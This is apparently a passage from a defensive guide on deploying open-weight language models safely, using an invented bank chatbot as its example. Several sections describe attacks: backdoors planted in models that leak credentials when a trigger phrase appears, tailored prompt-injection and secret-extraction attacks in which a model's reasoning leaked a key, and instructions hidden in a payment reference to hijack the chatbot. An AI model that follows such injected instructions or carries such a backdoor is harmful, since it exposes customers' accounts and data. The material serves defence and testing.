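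Guards built for conversation can do very badly on tool calls. *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduces a competing guard for agents, reports that Qwen3Guard scored above 80 out of 100 on some measures and below 4 on others. Granite Guardian has a check for tool calls, but *GraniteGuardian*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, describes it as a test for hallucinated calls, meaning calls that do not fit the available tools or the user's request. A well-formed call can still be harmful, for example if it deletes the wrong patient's records.

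A guard can also miss what an agent fails to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guards and their benchmarks mostly check whether an agent performs a forbidden action. If a hospital's agent renews a prescription without first checking for allergies, every action it took may be permitted, but skipping the check is dangerous. The hospital could program its own software to block the agent from renewing a prescription until the check is complete.

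### A guard protects only the service that runs it

A guard on a hospital's chatbot, like any filter, has no effect on copies of the language model that other people run. A hospital that chooses Shieldstral must run the guard itself, because Mistral offers no hosted version, according to the company's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*. This requires only modest hardware, since Shieldstral fits on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

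An attacker who knows which published guard a service uses can also download it and, without sending anything to the service, look for requests it misses. Hu acknowledges that public error measurements could help an attacker find a guard that is weak on a particular harm, although companies need the same measurements to choose well.

It is unclear how many services run a guard. On Hugging Face, Shieldstral had 166 downloads in a month and Nemotron 3.5 had 7,444, compared with more than 3 million for gpt-oss-120b. Both guards came out in summer 2026, older ones may be more popular, and one download can serve many customers. Even so, these two guards can be protecting only a small share of open-weight model deployments.

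## What must a company do before it deploys an open-weight model?

A company that deploys an open-weight model must check that the file is genuine, test the version it will use, limit what the model can reach and prepare for faults. The provider of a closed model does part of this work for its customers. Organisations that run GLM-5.2 themselves must also handle access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing, and enforce their own policies, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many companies neglect this work.

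Suppose a bank wants a chatbot for customer service. It downloads a mid-sized open-weight model from Hugging Face and fine-tunes it on old conversations between customers and staff. It then compresses the weights to 4 bits each, so the model runs on cheaper hardware, and lets the model look up customers' accounts. The bank and the figures about it are invented.

The bank could start with a joint paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Microsoft's Scovetta (2026) announced it on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The two companies sort the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types. Both sell related products, such as Microsoft's security software and NVIDIA's packaged models, so they gain if companies adopt open weights and pay for help with them. But some of their advice costs almost nothing to follow. The paper is the first in a series, and later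 ones will cover the systems built around a model, which for this bank include the account lookup.

### Confirm where the file came from

The bank first needs to know that its copy is the file the developer published. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signing, which works as follows:

1. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. Changing a single weight changes the code.
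2. The developer signs the code with a private key that nobody else has.
3. The bank calculates the code for its own copy and checks the signature with the developer's public key, which it should get from somewhere other than the download page.

If the signature is valid, nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it. A published code without a signature is weaker evidence, because someone who takes over the download page can replace both the file and the code. If the developer has not signed the model, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record its integrity as an open risk.

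The bank should also check the file format. Help Net Security reports a warning from F5 Labs, a security research group, that developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, which can contain a hidden program that runs as soon as someone loads the file. A format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, avoids this danger. F5 Labs adds that a repository's own scans do not guarantee a file is safe.

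Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit can help identify which older model a developer started from, which a signature does not reveal. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that the kit first compares the designs of two models. If that is inconclusive, it compares their weights, including the geometric relationships between the numbers that represent words, which survive fine-tuning. The bank could use it to check a small company's claim that it trained a model from scratch. The kit can't detect sabotage, though, because a copy of Qwen with harmful additions would still match Qwen.

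A valid signature from a known developer and a safe file format are enough to move on to testing. The bank still won't know whether someone tampered with the training data or the developer's systems before the developer signed the file.

### Why tests can miss a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In 2026 researchers showed that planting one takes few resources. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. In a coding tool, the model disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. These experiments show that such attacks are possible but do not establish how common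 they are.

Suppose the bank tests 3,000 typical customer conversations and finds no failures. A rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tests

The bank can therefore be fairly sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations of this kind fail. But an attacker who knows the trigger phrase can simply type it, and the backdoor may then work every time. More tests of the same kind would reveal the backdoor only if a tester typed the phrase by chance. If the phrase is three words in a set order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities.

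Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Zentera, a security vendor, cites laboratory research in which planted behaviour survived safety training. It also describes tests by CrowdStrike in which details irrelevant to a coding task made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. A model's behaviour can depend on details that testers would not think to vary, even if nobody planted a backdoor.

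Some newer tools examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Briefly's *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* reports that Microsoft's scanner looks for three signs of a trigger's effect on a model's internal behaviour. Microsoft says the scanner raises few false alarms. Researchers have also tried to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, describes an August study by Huang and colleagues as the first systematic attempt to do this in models that use tools, with encouraging but incomplete results. Scanning is a useful extra check, but even if a scan finds nothing, the bank should still design its service so that a backdoor could do little damage.

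### Read what the developer tested

The model card and technical report should state which version the developer tested, whether filters were on, whether anyone tried to undo the safeguards, and which tests the model failed. The bank may find little of this information, since most of the model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met none of their criteria for testing open weights. It can use the Microsoft and NVIDIA categories to list what is missing. The table takes its examples of risk types from Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) and adds what each category could mean for the bank.

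| Category | Examples of risk types | Possible failure at the bank | In the first Artificial Analysis Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive cyber, malicious tool calls | The model looks up a stranger's account | Offensive cyber only |
| Data protection | Disclosure of personal or training data | The model repeats details from an old customer conversation | No |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety | A customer in debt mentions suicide and gets a dangerous answer | Yes, but not every type |
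| Human–AI interaction | Deception, sycophancy | The model agrees that an unaffordable loan is a good idea | No |
| Bias | Profiling, marginalisation | Customers get different advice depending on their names | No |

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December. The index runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, much as the bank would if it added none of its own. A model scores higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, so a model that refused everything would not come first. But the index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and omits those where the right answer depends on judgement or context. The bank could use it to rule out a model that readily helps with self-harm, but not to check whether a model protects account data.

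At this stage, the bank only needs to know which of its risks the developer tested and add the others to its own list. It can't know whether the developer ran tests and kept bad results private.

### Test the downloaded version

The bank should test the model before changing it, so that it can tell which faults its own changes caused. It doesn't have to write every test itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench, published on GitHub in December, provides tests and methods for correcting weaknesses, based on the same categories.

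Public tests have limits, however. In *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons warns that its safety test uses artificial single prompts and does not cover sustained interactions, and that a good grade means a model is low-risk compared with others, not that it is free of risk. Bank customers send several messages in a row, and some models handle this much worse than a single prompt. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study of open-weight models, Llama was among the models with the largest gap between single-prompt and multi-message results. Google's Gemma-3-1B performed more evenly across the two.

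Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) suggests that tailored attacks uncover much more than public tests do. Ubicloud, a cloud host, commissioned the study from Superagent.sh. The researchers first ran well-known public tests on three open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.8. An AI agent then invented attacks for each model and changed tactics when one failed. The researchers counted a success only if they could reproduce it and it survived a review for false positives. The table covers the two areas that matter most to the bank, prompt injection (another name for agent hijacking) and data protection (keeping secrets that the operator has given the model).

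| Model | Prompt injection: public tests (100 is safest) | Prompt injection: tailored attacks that worked | Data protection: public tests (100 is safest) | Data protection: tailored attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 3 of 12 | 80.5 | 0 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8 | 9 of 15 | 74.2 | 6 of 12 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 99.4 | 11 of 12 | 75.2 | 5 of 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.0 | 5 of 12 | 62.2 | 11 of 12 |

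Kimi and Nemotron looked as safe as Claude on the public prompt injection tests, but most of the tailored attacks on them worked. Many of the failures were in the reasoning, the text that some models write before the final answer. In one case, an attacker asked DeepSeek to compare a new access key with a secret one. The final answer was a harmless status message, but the reasoning contained the full secret key, and DeepSeek's API returned both. A test that checked only the final answer would have missed the leak.

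The table does not support a precise ranking, because each model faced few attacks and the agent chose different ones for each. The researchers also used Claude to help run and write the study, in which Claude came first. They accessed Claude through Anthropic's service, with whatever safeguards Anthropic runs there. They suggest those safeguards are the most likely reason for its lead, but they did not test this. The study promotes a guardrail layer that a host could sell for use around open models. Even so, the results of the two kinds of test differ enough that the bank should not rely on public tests alone.

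For a baseline, the bank needs a fixed set of tests it can repeat and a round of tailored attacks by people who did not build the chatbot. Even if the chatbot passes the tests and withstands these attacks, one that nobody tried could still succeed.

### Test again after each change

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and quantisation can weaken or strengthen them, so the bank should run the same tests on the downloaded model, the fine-tuned one and the 4-bit copy. It also needs tests that fit its business, because a general safety test detected little of the damage to the loan model described earlier. For example, the bank could ask the model for the same financial advice under different names and compare the answers.

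If too few prompts go into the comparison, chance can hide a real loss. For refusal rates p₁ before and p₂ after a change, each measured on n prompts, the margin of error of the difference is roughly:

margin ≈ 2 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

If refusals drop from 90% to 85%, the bank could not tell the drop from chance with 100 test prompts, because the margin of error is about 9 points. A test that size would still reveal a collapse in refusals. With 400 prompts, the margin is just under 5 points, barely small enough to detect the drop.

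Fine-tuning on old conversations also creates a risk that the model will memorise customers' details and repeat them to someone else. The bank should first remove names and account numbers from the training data. It can also add the details of a few invented customers to the data and, after training, try to make the model reveal them. If the model does, it might reveal real customers' details too.

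The final test has to run the 4-bit file with the same serving software, settings, standing instructions and guard model that the bank will use for customers. It should also cover every language the bank offers the service in. Once the file passes, the bank can record its hash and deploy only that file.

The bank should decide in advance how large a drop it will accept, since a team close to a launch date may find reasons to accept a bad result. Even if the results stay within that limit, the tests may have missed rare failures. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, a bank with a million conversations a year could still have up to about 1,000 failures a year.

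### Restrict the tools and data

Zentera argues that companies should limit what a model can access, because tests can't prove that it has no hidden behaviour. Zentera is a vendor and may profit from this advice, but ProjectDiscovery's experiment supports it. The backdoored model could leak credentials only because it had access to them.

In a careless design, the bank's chatbot can send any account number to the customer database. In a safer one, the customer logs in, and the model can only request something like "balance" or "last ten payments". Ordinary software then adds the customer number from the login. Because the model can't choose the account, even an attacker who controls it completely can't use it to open someone else's.

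The difference matters because attackers can get text into the bank's records. Someone could send a customer one cent and write instructions for the chatbot in the payment reference. When the customer asks about recent payments, the model reads those instructions. In the careless design, the instructions might make the model collect other people's balances. In the safer one, they could still make it give this customer false information, such as a fraudster's phone number presented as the bank's. The bank can reduce that risk by having its software remove any phone number or link that is not on an approved list.

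iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in tests by the safety startup Gray Swan, hidden instructions succeeded within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Even the lower rate would be worrying in a chatbot that thousands of strangers can attack.

The chatbot in the example should have read-only access to data and be unable to move money or contact outside websites. The bank should keep passwords and keys out of the system prompt and hide the chatbot's reasoning from customers.

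The bank can check these limits more thoroughly than it can check the model. A tester takes the model's place and sends the lookup software any request they can think of. If the tester can't reach another customer's account, the model probably can't either. Like any banking software, the lookup software may still have an undiscovered bug, and these limits don't stop the model from giving bad advice.

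### Log use and prepare for incidents

The bank must monitor the chatbot itself because no outside provider does. NHIMG, which sells security training, recommends monitoring prompts, outputs and tool calls. The bank should also record the model version and the guard model's classification, so it can reconstruct what happened. The logs will contain private financial details and need as much protection as the accounts.

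A simple program can check every account lookup against the customer's login, but bad answers are harder to find. If staff read 300 randomly chosen conversations a week, they have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 conversation in 100, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that affects 1 in 10,000. So they should also read complaints and any conversations the guard flags. The logs are good enough if staff can trace any lookup to a customer and a model version, though staff can't tell from them how many bad answers went unnoticed.

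The developer probably doesn't know that the bank uses its model, so the bank may get no warning about a new weakness. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to watch for new misuse techniques, newly reported vulnerabilities, new variants of the model and changes to the repositories that distribute it. They also advise acting quickly, because attackers may read the same reports.

The incident plan should name the people who can switch the chatbot off at any hour. They need two switches, one for account lookups and one for the whole service. If the lookups seem to be at fault, the chatbot can keep answering questions about opening hours while human staff handle accounts.

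Cisco's work on tracing models also helps companies find the source of a failure. According to Help Net Security, a company that doesn't know a model's history can't tell whether a problem started in the model, in an older model it came from, or in fine-tuning. A bank that kept all three tested versions can repeat the failed conversation on each. If the downloaded model fails too, the fault probably came from the developer. If only the fine-tuned model and its 4-bit copy fail, the bank should check its training data. If only the 4-bit copy fails, it should check the compression.

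The bank may also have to bear the cost of an incident. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that a company hosting its own model may have no indemnity, which is a provider's promise to cover losses from harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory answers. The firm recommends human review, documentation and technical safeguards.

A successful rehearsal is the best evidence that the plan works. If staff can switch off account lookups within minutes and find the affected customers in the logs, the bank is reasonably prepared, although a real attack may differ from the one it rehearsed.

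### Plan the replacement

Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* lists stability as an advantage of open weights. The model stays the same until the company changes it, so a provider's update can't suddenly alter a chatbot's answers. But any fault also remains until the company removes it.

If the bank's own fine-tuning caused the fault, staff can go back to an earlier version, provided they kept one. If the fault came with the downloaded weights, all the bank's versions probably have it, and the bank needs a corrected release or a different model. Curata's *Open-Weight Models in the Enterprise* warns that companies may have to pay for fine-tuning again whenever the underlying model changes. The bank should keep its cleaned training data, settings and tests so that it can reuse them.

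The bank could also keep a second model ready, preferably from another family. Cisco's kit can help check that the two do not share an origin, since related models may share a fault. The bank needs to run the full set of tests on the second model before an emergency. A cheaper plan is to send all customers to human staff, which is adequate if the bank has enough of them for the weeks it would take to replace the model.

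### Running the model oneself or renting it

Instead of running the model itself, the bank could rent it from a cloud company. That company would then do some of the work, but the bank would see less of how it was done.

| Question | Bank runs the model | Bank rents it from a host |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the file? | The bank | The host, if its checks cover that model |
| Who chooses the compression and settings? | The bank | Usually the host |
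| Who provides filters? | The bank | The host may offer some; the bank must find out which are on |
| Who processes customers' messages? | Only the bank | The host too |
| Who decides when the model changes? | The bank | The host, unless the contract prevents it |
| Who pays for harm? | Usually the bank | Depends on the contract |

Large hosts check some files. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft scans prominent models on its platform for malicious code, backdoors and tampering, under a policy it published in March 2025. The bank should ask whether its chosen model counts as prominent. NVIDIA says it signs the models it packages for customers and audits their code and weights. These checks can replace much of the first step but not the later tests. In *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft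 tells customers to test any model as part of their complete system.

Some hosts also filter requests. In Ubicloud's study, Moonshot's service blocked three prompts before they reached Kimi K2.6, and the researchers left these out of Kimi's score. A bank that rents the model from another host might not get this protection.

The same weights can probably behave differently at different hosts, though the evidence is mostly indirect. In the experiment described earlier, compressing the KV cache, which a host could do without changing the weights, greatly reduced refusals. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 and Ubicloud's study compared real services, but neither can isolate the effect of the host. Ubicloud's study used a different provider for each model.

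The bank can compare two hosts by sending both the same 400 prompts with the same settings and repeating the test every month. It should also ask for a contract that fixes the model version and compression and requires notice of any change. Otherwise, a test from January may not apply to the service customers use in March.

### When the savings survive the safety work

Cost is a major reason to choose an open-weight model. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that in a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these models over the next year. The online bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

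That figure covers only coding costs, and the report gives no amount for testing, monitoring or security. Coding also differs from customer service, because an engineer can review a program before using it, while a customer often can't tell when a bank's chatbot is wrong. So the example bank should not expect the same 90% saving.

The computing for tests is fairly cheap. Running 5,000 prompts on three versions of the model produces 15,000 answers. At five seconds each, one at a time, this takes about 21 hours on hardware the bank already has. Tailored attacks cost more per attempt. If each of 60 attack ideas cost about $46, as much as one of the UK AI Security Institute's long hacking runs with GLM-5.2, the total would be under $3,000.

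Staff time is probably the larger expense. Account restrictions, logs and an incident plan would be necessary with a closed model too, so the comparison should include only the additional work. Assume that the bank needs one more specialist to check, retest and replace models, part of another person's time to run them, and some outside testing, at a total of $300,000 a year. It comes out ahead only if the saving is larger than that:

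smallest bill at which the bank saves money = additional safety cost / share of the bill saved

The bill is what the bank would pay each year for a closed model, and the saving is net of hardware or hosting fees.

| Share of the bill saved | Smallest yearly bill at which the bank saves money |
|---|---|
| 90% | $333,000 |
| 50% | $600,000 |
| 20% | $1.5 million |

After paying for the safety work, a small bank with a yearly bill of $100,000 would lose money even if the open-weight model cut that bill by 90%, while a bank with a $5 million bill would save $4.2 million. The cost of the safety work grows more with the number of models and risky uses than with the number of messages, so large users are much more likely to benefit. A smaller company could lower this cost by renting a model from a host that checks its files. Skipping fine-tuning would also lower it, partly by removing one round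 of tests.

A company can use both open and closed models. NVIDIA often recommends open models where control and predictable costs matter, and closed services for the most demanding general tasks. It also acknowledges that open models require people who can evaluate, secure and monitor them, which is more credible because NVIDIA profits from their use. The example bank might use a closed service for general questions and run its own model for account lookups. That could cost more than using a closed service for everything, but customers' account data would stay on the bank's own machines.
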